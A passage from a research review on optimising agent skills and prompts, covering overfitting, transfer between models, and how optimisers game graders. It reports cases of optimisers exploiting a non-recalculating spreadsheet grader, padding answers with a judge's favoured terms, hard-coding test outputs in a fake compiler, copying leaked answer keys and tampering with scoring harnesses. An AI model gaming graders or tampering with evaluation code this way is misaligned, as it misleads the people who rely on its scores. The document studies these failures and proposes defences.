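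A person or a model might be able to spot such rules by reading the skill. To test this, Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol rate each finished skill from its text alone, giving the most weight to whether it described a reusable procedure or hard-coded details. When they compared pairs of skills within each benchmark, the higher-rated skill also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs (86%).

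This figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because 36 of the pairs involve the researchers' own method, GSO, which had the best test score on every benchmark. GSO is designed to write a general guide without task details, which suits the rating questions. On SpreadsheetBench, where overfitting was worst, the judge agreed with the test scores in 13 of 21 pairs, but six of those 13 were wins for GSO. Among the other methods, 14 pairs differed in test score, and the judge picked the better skill in 7 of them, as expected by chance.

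The judge did no better on single edits. It predicted that both of the edits above would do harm. Across 45 edits, the correlation between its predictions and the actual change in test score was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on RBioBench. Optimisers therefore still need to run an edit to learn its effect.

### Eight epochs on spreadsheets

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvoReg*, followed one SkillOpt run on SpreadsheetBench for eight epochs, twice the default. They tested each epoch's skill on 40 familiar workbooks and on 40 with a different structure. The second group had similar instructions but more sheets, merged cells and formulas that refer to other sheets. The pass rates, in percent, were:

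| Skill | Validation | Familiar workbooks | Different structure | Length relative to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 28.3 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 1 |
| After epoch 1 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 35.8 | 5 |
| After epoch 4 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 46.7 | 14 |
| After epoch 8 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 37.5 | 24 |

Between epochs 4 and 8, the skill got better on workbooks with a familiar structure and worse on those with a different one. Nie and colleagues see this as overfitting. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they picked the peak after seeing the results of a single run. Of the 40 workbooks with a different structure, the skill did worse on 13 and better on 5, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

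The run also appears to have had no working gate. Nie and colleagues switched off validation-based stopping, and the validation score fell by more than 11 points between epochs 1 and 4. SkillOpt usually accepts one to four updates with a gate, compared with 32 in this run. But choosing by validation score would still have missed the most transferable skill, because it would have picked the one from epoch 1, which was the best on familiar workbooks but 11 points below the peak on the others.

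### Moving a skill to another model

A company that has paid for an optimised skill may want to use it with a cheaper model, or with next year's. Yang and colleagues tested whether SkillOpt's skills survive such a move. They also moved skills between the Codex and Claude Code harnesses, with GPT-5.5 as the model throughout. The scores, in percent, were:

| Move | Benchmark | No skill | Skill optimised for the new setting | Moved skill |
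|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | SpreadsheetBench | 23.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 32.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Codex to Claude Code | SpreadsheetBench | 22.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| Claude Code to Codex | SpreadsheetBench | 27.5 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
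| Codex to Claude Code | LiveMath | 40.8 | 56.5 | 42.4 |
| Claude Code to Codex | LiveMath | 35.2 | 78.4 | 48.0 |

Every skill moved to a new setting did at least as well as no skill. Yang and colleagues conclude on Microsoft's website that the skills are not overfit to a single model, benchmark or harness. But moving a skill between models gained 5.6 points on average, while optimising a new one gained 13.1. Several of the gains from moved skills are no larger than the 4.8-point difference between two SkillOpt runs with the same setup on LiveMath.

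*SkillAdam* (2026), from another group, reports a better result with SkillOpt. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 63.1% on six benchmarks using skills moved from GPT-5.5. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same model averaged 48.9% with no skill and 64.3% with skills written for it. If the test sets match, the moved skills kept about nine tenths of that gain.

Skills optimised for a small model seem to transfer less well. According to *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 53.2% on SpreadsheetBench with a SkillOpt skill written for the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. That is about halfway between Yang and colleagues' scores for GPT-5.4 with no skill and with a skill written for it. *SKILL.PNG* (2026) optimised a text skill on the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and found that it transferred only weakly to three other models. In 120 transfers between models, the skills in *SkillGen* did not lower performance 70%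 of the time and raised it by more than 5 points 42% of the time. The 70% includes skills that SkillGen had discarded, which count as no change.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Scale AI, had coding agents improve a target agent running on GPT-4.1 mini by editing its whole harness, including prompts, tools and code. They then ran the finished harnesses with other models. Of 22 combinations, 12 improved, one stayed the same and nine got worse. Two gains of more than 20 points account for nearly all of the average improvement. The researchers call this "fragile cross-model generalization".

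Six of the nine losses come from harnesses by GPT-5.2-Codex that had not helped GPT-4.1 mini either, so there was no gain to carry over. The harnesses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did help the original model, which makes them the fairer test. Their effects, in points, were:

| Benchmark | Gain on GPT-4.1 mini | Change on other models |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | +34 | GPT-4.1 +24, Claude Sonnet 4.5 +22 |
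| GAIA (multi-step research) | +13 | GPT-4.1 +7, Gemini Flash −6, Qwen3-30B +5, Qwen3-4B +8 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | +11 | GPT-4.1 +2, Gemini Flash 0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | +5 | GPT-4.1 +2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −5, Qwen3-30B +4, Qwen3-4B −7 |

GPT-4.1, from the same family as the original model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained on all four benchmarks, and all the losses were on models from other families. The gains were likely to shrink somewhat on other models anyway, because the GPT-4.1 mini results come from the best of three runs and are probably inflated. Yang and colleagues moved skills only within the GPT-5.4 family, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

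Whether a rule transfers probably depends on what it is about. A rule about the task, such as where a workbook keeps its prices, can help any model, but a workaround for one model's habits may mislead another. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that LiveMath skills written with two Qwen models raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5% in one case and 73.9% in the other, while some model-specific workarounds lowered other models' scores.

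Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Skill Transfer* that weak models also get less from a skill because they skip steps it leaves out, whereas strong models fill them in. Their method compares the two models' attempts, finds where the weak one departs from the strong one and adds the missing steps to the skill. The revised skills raised the weak models' pass rates and also helped the strong ones. Learning from several models at the start may be better still. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills built from several models' rollouts scored 73.1%, compared with 36.0 to 59.4% for skills built from a single model's.

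### Moving a skill to another harness or kind of work

The largest gain in SkillOpt's transfer tests came from moving a spreadsheet skill from Codex to Claude Code, which raised the score by 59.7 points. The moved skill scored slightly higher than the one optimised in Claude Code. This is good evidence that the skill was not a list of Codex commands. But much of the gain probably comes from the rule about writing static values, which the grader rewards in either harness, so we can infer little from it about skills for other work. On LiveMath, the same move gained 1.6 points, a tenth of what a new optimisation gained.

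Moving optimised skills or agents to a different kind of task has mostly had small or mixed effects. A skill that SkillOpt optimised on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, raised scores on another set, Omni-MATH, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* moved a skill for PDF documents between two professional roles, labelled PM and DS, and the score fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. In one VeRO run, the optimiser raised an agent's GAIA score by 5.75 points by adding a tool that verified answers in several steps. The same agent then lost 17.8 points on SimpleQA, where most questions need only a quick lookup.

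### Writing a fresh skill for every task

Piao and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by writing a new skill for each task. Their method, GSO (Generalizable Skill Optimization), keeps a general guide to writing skills. The model reads the guide and the task's files, writes a skill for that task, uses it and then discards it, so a column name from one task cannot carry over to the next.

The guide has six parts, which cover reading the task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, diagnosing a failure and repairing the output. When a training task fails, the model traces the failure to the first wrong step and rewrites only the part of the guide that should have prevented it. GSO then runs the old and new guides on the same validation tasks. If the new guide repairs R tasks and breaks B, GSO keeps it only if

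R − 2B > 0.

Unlike SkillOpt's gate, this rule would reject the bakery edit that repaired six workbooks and broke four.

GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks. Its results, with scores in percent and gains in points, were:

| Benchmark | Best other method, test score | GSO, test score | GSO, training gain | GSO, test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 40.0 | 60.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
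| RBioBench Clinical | 64.7 | 76.5 | 5.0 | 17.6 |
| RBioBench Omics | 43.5 | 60.9 | 5.0 | 17.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.0 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| HealthBench | 32.4 | 36.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| SciVisAgentBench | 61.4 | 70.0 | −5.0 | 11.7 |

The comparison is unequal because GSO, unlike the other methods, makes an extra model call on every test task to write the skill, checks its output and may retry once. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the results show that the method works as a whole, but not which part causes the gain. Running GSO with its original hand-written guide and giving SkillOpt the same retry would help to separate the causes.

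GSO's gains also follow a strange pattern. Preventing overfitting should bring the test gain up to the training gain, but on five of the six benchmarks GSO either gained more than twice as much in testing as in training, or gained in testing after losing in training. A single retry probably doesn't explain this by itself, since an agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment that made five attempts and judged its own work gained only about 4 points. GSO's lead is promising but hard to interpret until someone repeats the comparison. A user would also pay for the extra call on every task.

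### Limiting how a skill grows

Nie and colleagues keep the persistent skill and try to restrain it. Their method, SkillEvoReg, wraps around an existing optimiser such as SkillOpt and adds three safeguards, which borrow from techniques against overfitting in neural networks:

- **Skill dropout** hides random parts of the skill while the target model attempts the training tasks and the optimiser model writes its edits. The hidden parts then return. This should make new rules depend less on the exact wording of old ones.
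- **Complexity control** measures how much an edit adds to the skill. If the skill has grown too much, a model may merge, rewrite or delete the new text and closely related old text, but nothing else.
- **Counterexample validation** takes a training task that the agent solves with both the old and the new skill, then changes it to challenge an assumption in the edit. If only the new skill fails on the changed task, a model gets one chance to repair the edit.

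In eight-epoch runs of SkillOpt with and without these safeguards, the test scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Skill with the best validation score: SkillOpt | With SkillEvoReg | Skill after the last epoch: SkillOpt | With SkillEvoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 54.75 | 58.50 | 47.00 | 59.25 |
| SearchQA | 80.46 | 81.14 | 80.86 | 80.39 |
| LiveMath | 34.79 | 35.02 | 36.41 | 30.18 |

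A user would normally take the skill with the best validation score, and its advantage is 3.75 points on spreadsheets and less than one point on the other two, compared with 12 points on spreadsheets after the last epoch. The clearer benefit is that the final skills were 61 to 77% shorter, which saves tokens on every task. In a test of the parts on spreadsheets, dropout alone raised the final score from 47.0 to 57.5 and complexity control alone raised it to 55.5. Counterexample validation changed nothing in that run.

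The loss on LiveMath shows that pruning can remove a rule that the benchmark rewards. SkillOpt repeatedly added instructions to favour the answer option that a stronger result can be proved, and SkillEvoReg merged them. Most of the loss comes from the 92 of 217 test questions where that option is correct. The rule would be of little use on maths problems without such an option, so SkillEvoReg's lower-scoring skill may transfer better.

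The safeguards add no model calls once the skill is in use, but they require extra calls and trial runs during optimisation, so running both versions for eight epochs doesn't give them equal budgets. Nie and colleagues also applied the method to growing libraries of skills. After learning from 50 tasks in each of five fields, the libraries were smaller in every field, and scores on 50 new tasks were 0.5 to 5.3 points higher in four of the five.

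### Re-testing solved tasks

*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against edits that fix some failures but break tasks the agent could already solve. It diagnoses the failures and writes four candidate skills, some changing a single rule and others revising several related ones. It tries all four on the failed tasks, then runs the best two on the full set, including the tasks already solved. It accepts a candidate only if the total rises and the number of newly broken tasks stays below a limit. One candidate for Kimi K2.6 on SpreadsheetBench expanded a rule from 87 to 150 lines. It fixed 20 tasks but broke 23, so SkillBoost rejected it.

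Lin and colleagues tested six combinations of model and benchmark, and removing the re-test lowered the score in all of them, by 3.2 to 12.5 points. This is fairly direct evidence that the re-test helps. However, the paper gives inconsistent scores for the complete system on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. With Kimi K2.6, the system scored 34.7 in the main results but 20.8 in this comparison.

To measure overfitting, Lin and colleagues subtract the training score from the test score. The difference was between −0.6 and −26.7 points for SkillOpt and between −3.8 and +2.5 for SkillBoost. They do not subtract the result with no skill, so a single figure can't separate overfitting from the effect of harder test tasks. The comparison between the two methods is still valid if they used the same tasks. SkillBoost also had the higher test score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 9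 points on average.

Much of that lead may come from testing four candidates per round. With Qwen-3.7-max on SpreadsheetBench, SkillBoost scored 61.1 with one candidate per round, 77.9 with four and 80.4 with eight. SkillOpt, which tests one, scored 73.9. SkillBoost with one candidate also trailed SkillOpt on ALFWorld, though only slightly. Lin and colleagues report that the two methods use a similar number of optimisation tokens per round, because SkillBoost runs most candidates only on the failed tasks.

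The skills also transferred between models, with modest gains. Lin and colleagues optimised them on Claude Opus 4.6 and tested them with DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on four benchmarks. The transferred skills beat human-written ones in all eight model-benchmark pairs, by 4.3 points on average. On the benchmarks other than BFCL, they scored 4 to 15 points below skills that SkillBoost had optimised for the new model.

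SkillBoost outperformed SkillOpt elsewhere, but never did so in Huang and colleagues' experiments with EvoSkill v2, a rival system.

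## Can the optimiser learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task?

Researchers can detect an overfit skill by testing it on new tasks. This doesn't detect evaluation gaming, in which a skill raises the score by exploiting how the grader computes it, without improving the work. A grader that misses a certain kind of error will miss it on new tasks too, so the full gain in score carries over.

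In the notation used earlier, both the measured score Ĵ(s) and the true average J(s) come from the grader. Write Q(s) for the average score that a careful user would give the same work. Then

Ĵ(s) − Q(s) = [Ĵ(s) − J(s)] + [J(s) − Q(s)].

The first bracket contains luck and overfitting, which testing on a large set of fresh tasks removes. The second contains the grader's errors, which remain as long as the same grader scores the fresh tasks. Suppose the bakery's final skill passes 75% of the validation workbooks and 72% of a large set of new ones, but the owner finds only 40% of the new ones usable. Luck and overfitting account for 3 points of the 35-point gap, and the grader's errors account for the other 32.

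A validation gate keeps any edit that raises Ĵ, whether or not it also raises Q, so it selects for edits that game the grader. Stricter gates do not help, because the rules that guard against luck, such as a minimum margin or a second run, favour edits with a large and steady effect, and these include exploits that work on nearly every task.

### The spreadsheet grader that did not recalculate

The clearest case comes from an earlier version of EvoSkill v2, the optimiser that accepts every revision, when it was trying to get the highest score on SpreadsheetBench v2. The benchmark's grader compared the last result stored beside each formula with the one in an expected workbook, without recalculating the formula. According to Huang and colleagues, the evolver found this defect and wrote a skill with the instruction to repair the formula text and never recalculate.

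Presumably many stored values were already right, and recalculating would have replaced some of them with the results of a faulty repair. An agent that follows the instruction cannot find out whether its repair works, so a fault would show up when someone opens the workbook and lets Excel recalculate it.

Hiding the held-out tasks from the evolver doesn't help here, because the same grader would have rewarded the skill on those tasks too. For the published experiments, Huang and colleagues wrote a grader that first recalculates every formula. They found that some of the benchmark's own reference workbooks contained stored values that differed from the recalculated ones. Partly for this reason, they kept only 218 of the 297 tasks.

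### Pleasing a model that grades

A language model grader is easier to game because its verdict can depend on wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt optimisers in production, mostly on contract review. In the compliance tasks, the agent decided whether a clause broke a policy, quoted the offending text and gave its reasons. A judge model then compared those reasons with a human reviewer's.

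The judge weighted certain stock terms heavily. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of these terms, and the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in identifying violations did not change.

The size of this jump is uncertain. Each compliance set had fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80%, so the two rates must cover different numbers of cases. Still, Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

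Two other failures in Wahi's account do not involve a preference for particular words. In one, an optimiser working on the instructions for a model that rates code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole rating guide with a placeholder. The model's output then became unreadable to the harness, which silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because most reference ratings were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the empty guide. The problem was found only through a human audit.

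In the other case, a data-import bug labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported that one of them lacked mandatory tax clauses. The optimiser treated the report as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The cause was a wrong answer key rather than an exploit, but the effect on a real contract would be the same.

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, tried to measure how common gaming is. Their own optimiser, PrefPO, has a model compare the answers that two prompts produce, and a second step rewrites the losing prompt. They compared it with TextGrad on 148 requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length, on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-4.1 then read each final prompt three times and voted on whether it gamed the conditions. The results, in percent, were:

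| Prompts | Flagged as gaming | Passed all 20 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| PrefPO | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31 | 75.7 |
| Original requests | 12.8 | 39.9 for a single attempt |

No optimiser had changed the original requests, so the 12.8% is roughly the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate applied to all prompts and the judge missed nothing, the true shares would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. But the false-alarm rate may be higher for TextGrad, whose prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO. No person checked the judge's verdicts on gaming.

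One flagged prompt changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Others cut a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the user had never mentioned. Some of these edits look more like a safety margin than cheating, since 65 sentences do satisfy a request for at least 50. But someone who allowed 300 words because the subject needed them now gets at most 200, and the pass rate doesn't measure that loss. Singhal and colleagues argue that such edits make the answers worse, though they measured only the pass rate and the prompts themselves.

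### Perfect scores from graders that run the code

Graders that run code avoid a judge's preferences, but they too can reward bad work. In *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a model optimised harnesses for agents that complete missing code in C and C++ projects. A solution had to pass the project's tests and withstand an attack on a known security flaw. In one variant, the optimiser model could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new harness whose pass rate on the ordinary tests did not fall.

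This variant's reported score was 100% on both measures across its 30 tasks, while the starting harness had met both requirements on 46.7% of them. When the researchers read the winning harness's rollouts, they found that the code was not secure. They do not explain how it withstood the attacks. They blame the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the optimiser was learning from. This case may therefore be closer to overfitting than the spreadsheet case is.

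In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 large programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel, and let them run a set of visible tests without limit. A search program called AIDE kept developing the version with the highest score. For the C compiler task, an early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set.

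Codex later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored result. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it over the real compiler. A gate with a minimum margin would have chosen it too. New test programs exposed the trick immediately because it relied on particular inputs, not on a flaw in how the grader judged them.

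### Whom does the rule serve?

Two rules in the skills that SkillOpt produced are harder to classify. The first is the spreadsheet rule to write fixed numbers even when the user mentions formulas. It works around a fault in the grader, which marks a correct formula as wrong if the file holds no stored result for it.

The rule does no harm to someone who needs the figures for a report, but it leaves the bakery with totals that no longer update. If the grader recalculated formulas, correct ones would pass and the rule would be unnecessary, but fixed numbers would still pass too. To penalise them, the grader would have to change a price in the saved workbook, recalculate and check that the totals update correctly.

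The second is the LiveMath rule to prefer the strongest theorem that the model can justify. This is partly sound mathematics, because a question may well ask for the strongest true statement, but the rule also exploits the way the questions are built. In 92 of Nie and colleagues' 217 questions, the right option was that a stronger result can be proved. An agent that chose this option whenever it appeared would get at least 42% of the test right without doing any mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 37.6% without a skill in Yang and colleagues' experiments, though their test questions may differ.

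The rule therefore serves a test-taker. A mathematician with an open question has no list of options to rank.

Wahi suggests sorting such rules by asking whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case, and whether the reason for it comes from the field of work or from the test. "Look for the header row before reading the data" passes because real workbooks have headers in odd places. The rule about fixed numbers would still hold on new test cases, but only because of the grader, so it fails the second question.

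The wording of a rule may not show whether it serves the task or only satisfies the grader, so someone has to know where the rule came from. For example, a limit on contract length is sound if it comes from company policy but suspect if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases, even if the wording is identical.

Rules about the form of an answer, such as those in GEPA's prompt for competition maths, usually cause less trouble because they stop the grader from rejecting correct answers. Harmful gaming gets the grader to accept wrong or worse work.

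### Does more optimisation make gaming worse?

SpecBench offers some evidence on this question, though its agents edit code, not skills. Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests combine several features in ways that the specification already requires. For a program c, the gap is

Δ(c) = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the hidden tests.

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Code was 43 to 48 points with each of three search methods. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step of the search for all the agents, and the worst tenth of cases often got worse as the search went on. Under two of the search methods, the typical gap grew after many steps. The third, which works on one version at a time and keeps the best so far, had a flatter curve.

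Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The cause was unfinished work, but the visible score was as misleading as if the program had used a lookup table.

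Improving the visible tests helped only sometimes. Adding tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the C compiler by 25 points and hardly changed it on several other tasks. Richer tests give an agent information it lacked, which helps only if the agent is capable of doing the task.

How gaming develops also depends on what the optimiser changes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three cases:

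| | Training the weights | Selecting among answers | Editing a prompt or skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model itself | Which of several answers the system returns | The instructions for every later task |
| What remains afterwards | A new model | The scorer and the selection rule | A text file |
| What a person can inspect | Numbers that are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice among them | Every added or deleted sentence |
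| Main difficulty | Flawed behaviour can become common on all inputs | More candidates expose rarer errors in the scorer | A small change in the text can have a large effect |

Selection can only return something that the model already produces now and then. Suppose the model uses some trick in 1% of its answers and the grader always prefers it. With n answers to choose from, the trick appears with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 8% for eight answers and 63% for a hundred. There is also a limit on how far selection can move the system from the model's usual behaviour. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the shift is at most

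ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 1.2 for eight answers.

An edit budget provides no such limit, because one sentence in a skill can make the model do something every time that it previously did 1% of the time. Skill optimisers combine the two mechanisms by selecting the highest-scoring of many candidate edits and then applying it to every later task. However, a person can find the sentence and delete it, which is impossible with a change to the weights.

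The framework contains proofs and a small worked calculation but no new experiments on language models. Under this framework, a grader that marks every answer ten points too high does not harm optimisation, because it still ranks the candidates correctly. The dangerous errors are those that an edit can make larger.

### Optimisers that can reach the scoring code

Systems that rewrite their own harness can also change how the score is computed, recorded or used. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) uses "harness tampering" for edits that make a system look better without improving it, or that break rules about access, records or completeness. Wang, Zhang and Shao had GPT-5.6 Luna audit the published runs of five systems. The share of iterations with at least one finding ranged from 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for good workflows, to 84.6% for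 ADAS, in which a model designs new agents, and was 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

These are a model's findings, not confirmed cases. In a test with planted edits, the same auditor located 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits made at the same places. If each iteration contained ten edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, nearly half of all clean iterations would produce a finding. Ordinary edits probably look less suspicious than the planted ones, so the real share should be lower, but the findings still need checking by hand, especially where the reported rates are high.

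An optimiser that can change only the text of one skill has far fewer ways to tamper with the grader. But skills can include scripts, and a script that runs in the same environment as the grader may be able to reach the grader's files.

### Which defence stops which failure?

No single safeguard covers all these cases:

| What goes wrong | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds stored answers, or the optimiser sees test tasks | Keep answers, graders and task lists where neither can reach them | Flaws in the grader |
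| An edit changes the scoring files | Restore the files before each evaluation | Exploits that leave the files alone |
| A broken candidate scores well by accident | Have a program check the file and its output format before scoring | Faults that nobody wrote a check for |
| The skill copies a judge's favourite wording | Track a second measure that never influences the optimiser | Errors that both measures share |
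| A rule suits the benchmark and not the user | Have someone who knows the work read the edits | Effects that the text does not reveal |

The first row matters even when nobody expects cheating. In early runs, Wahi's agents worked in folders that still held the results of earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers from those files and got a perfect score on 47 contract cases. With the files removed and no tools available, the same skill scored 68.1%.

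Wahi noticed because the answer key for one faulty test case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation. No honest agent would do that, so a perfect score meant that something was wrong. Wahi now plants one impossible case in each set. This can reveal leaks that nobody thought of, but it might not catch an agent that copied only some of the answers.

EvoSkill v2 keeps only training material on the evolver's machine. It also has a separate agent manage the task list, because an evolver that controlled the list could raise the score by dropping the tasks it fails.

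Yu and colleagues tested what happens when the scoring files are unprotected by removing the isolated container and the step that restores the files. The agent went straight to the evaluation script, and the run reported 100% on everything. Restoring both protections blocked that route, but the insecure harness with the perfect score came from a run that had all the protections in place.

Simple programs can catch broken candidates with little computation. Before any model reviews an edit, Wahi's system counts the new rules and examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still has the required output format. The system blocks any edit that fails, even if the reviewing model would approve it. Over about 50 iterations, it rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the measured pass rate, and three contained instructions for the agent to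 read files or run commands.

The reviewing model had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that took it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Letting the optimiser try again after a rejection may also teach it which edits the reviewer approves. Wahi's optimiser keeps the reviewer's objections in its context for up to three attempts, so an edit approved on the third may be better, or may only answer the objections without being better.

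One possible remedy for gaming is to give the judge better instructions, which Wahi tried on the code ratings. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra checks did not raise exact agreement with the reference ratings above the starting 46.3%. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the same rating guide, raised it to 51.9%. That gain is only three more matches on 54 code folders, from a single run, and a model had written the reference ratings for 39 of the folders. The result is a reason to try asking for the reasons first, but only weak evidence that rewriting a rating guide never works.

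### The second measure

In the contract study, precision exposed the vocabulary trick because it was a separate measure that the trick did not affect. Adding a second measure need not take much computation, because a second program can score the stored rollouts without running the tasks again. In Wahi's largest run, running the tasks took about 45 million tokens, while writing and reviewing an edit took about 15,000.

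A second grader has to be a different kind of check from the first, because more tests of the same sort mostly miss the same things. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that hidden test cases improved the detection of gaming only slightly, while a model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. SpecBench's hidden tests revealed a great deal of gaming, probably because they combine features that the visible tests check one at a time.

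The second measure also has to stay out of the optimisation loop. If the team rejects every skill that does badly on it and starts another run, the skills that survive will tend to satisfy both measures, and the process will favour skills that exploit any error the two have in common. It is safer to use the second measure rarely, and to investigate the cause of any disagreement before starting another run.

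People can review the edits by reading them because finished skills are short. A bookkeeper would object to "never recalculate" without needing to run a test. People are also better placed than a program to judge whether a rule serves the user. They may still approve a bad rule if they read it next to the failure that prompted it, since almost any edit sounds reasonable as an answer to a real failure. Yu and colleagues therefore hide the failure records from the model that screens their edits for overfitting, though they don't report its detection rates. Reading cannot replace testing, because a harmless-looking sentence can have effects that no reader predicts.

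### What isolation cannot fix

The optimiser can find the grader's flaws from scores alone, without seeing the grader's code, because any edit that exploits a flaw scores higher and is kept. Detailed feedback probably speeds this up. Expected values and error messages help the optimiser diagnose real mistakes, which is why GEPA and ACE benefit from them, but they also reveal what the grader checks and ignores. None of these studies tested whether gaming is more common with detailed feedback than with pass-or-fail results alone.

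People therefore have to test the grader before the run. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason why the user, rather than an agent, supplies the grader for EvoSkill v2. One useful test is to run the grader on work whose quality is already known. For the bakery, the test work could include a workbook with correct formulas but no stored values, one with a broken formula but a correct stored value, and one with fixed numbers where the owner wants formulas. The original SpreadsheetBench grader would have rejected the first, and the v2 grader would have accepted the second.

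### Improving the grader during the run

*DUET* (2026) optimises the grader alongside the skill. It alternates between improving the prompts and skills of an agent that does the tasks and those of a second agent that grades them, while the underlying models stay fixed. The reasoning is that a better agent makes different mistakes, which the old grader may miss, and that its new attempts provide the evidence for improving the grader.

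If the only requirement is that the two agents agree, a lenient grader and a mediocre agent could satisfy it. The standard for good work therefore has to come from outside the pair.

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of ten reference items for this purpose. Its method, Double Ratchet, builds a metric from small checks that each look for one kind of defect. The loop tries different combinations of checks and favours those that agree with the reference items and with the general verdict on unlabelled outputs. The method audits the result with a second reference set that the loop never reads. People can read the finished metric, unlike the private reasoning of a judge model.

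The tests covered code generation, database queries and report writing. On new tasks, the skills achieved 88 to 110% of the gain that the same skill loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. This suggests that a team without a reliable grader can get most of the benefit. The results are weaker evidence about gaming, because the comparison for report writing uses a rubric that skills can game.

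The optimiser did game the metric, and a judge outside the loop detected it. The researchers' system then added one check that repaired the metric, after which a judge that knew the task preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it reached a verdict. Evolving the metric did not remove the need for a second measure, since the problem was found from outside the loop. Without the safeguards around the reference items, the metric became a check that detected nothing useful.

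Changing the grader also makes old scores useless for comparison, so the loop has to score the current skill again before it can tell whether the next edit helps. SkillOpt reuses its stored scores, so someone who adds a check halfway through a run must clear them. Otherwise the gate compares each new candidate's score from the stricter grader with the current skill's score from the old one, and it may reject good edits for the rest of the run.

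## What can optimisation damage that the score does not measure?

Even when a skill's gain is real and the grading is correct, optimisation can make the agent worse in ways that the benchmark does not test. The agent may use far more tokens to reach the same result, or carry out requests that it used to refuse. A gate that compares only scores cannot distinguish these changes from harmless ones.

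### The cost of extra turns

Higher token use is the side effect that researchers have measured best. In the Shanghai study, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, optimised skills raised input tokens by an average of 16% over the hand-written seed. The rise varied widely, from 8 to 43% across the nine optimised skills for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With eight of those nine, the agent read more in every test run than in any run with the seed, so chance can't explain the difference. Input also rose on tasks that the agent solved every time with both the seed and the optimised skill.

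Most of the extra tokens come from extra turns. A turn is one request to the model. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. Let F be the number of tokens that open every request (the skill, the task and the harness's own instructions), and let h be the number that each turn adds to the conversation. Turn r then reads F + (r − 1)h tokens, and an attempt with R turns reads

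X = RF + R(R − 1)h / 2.

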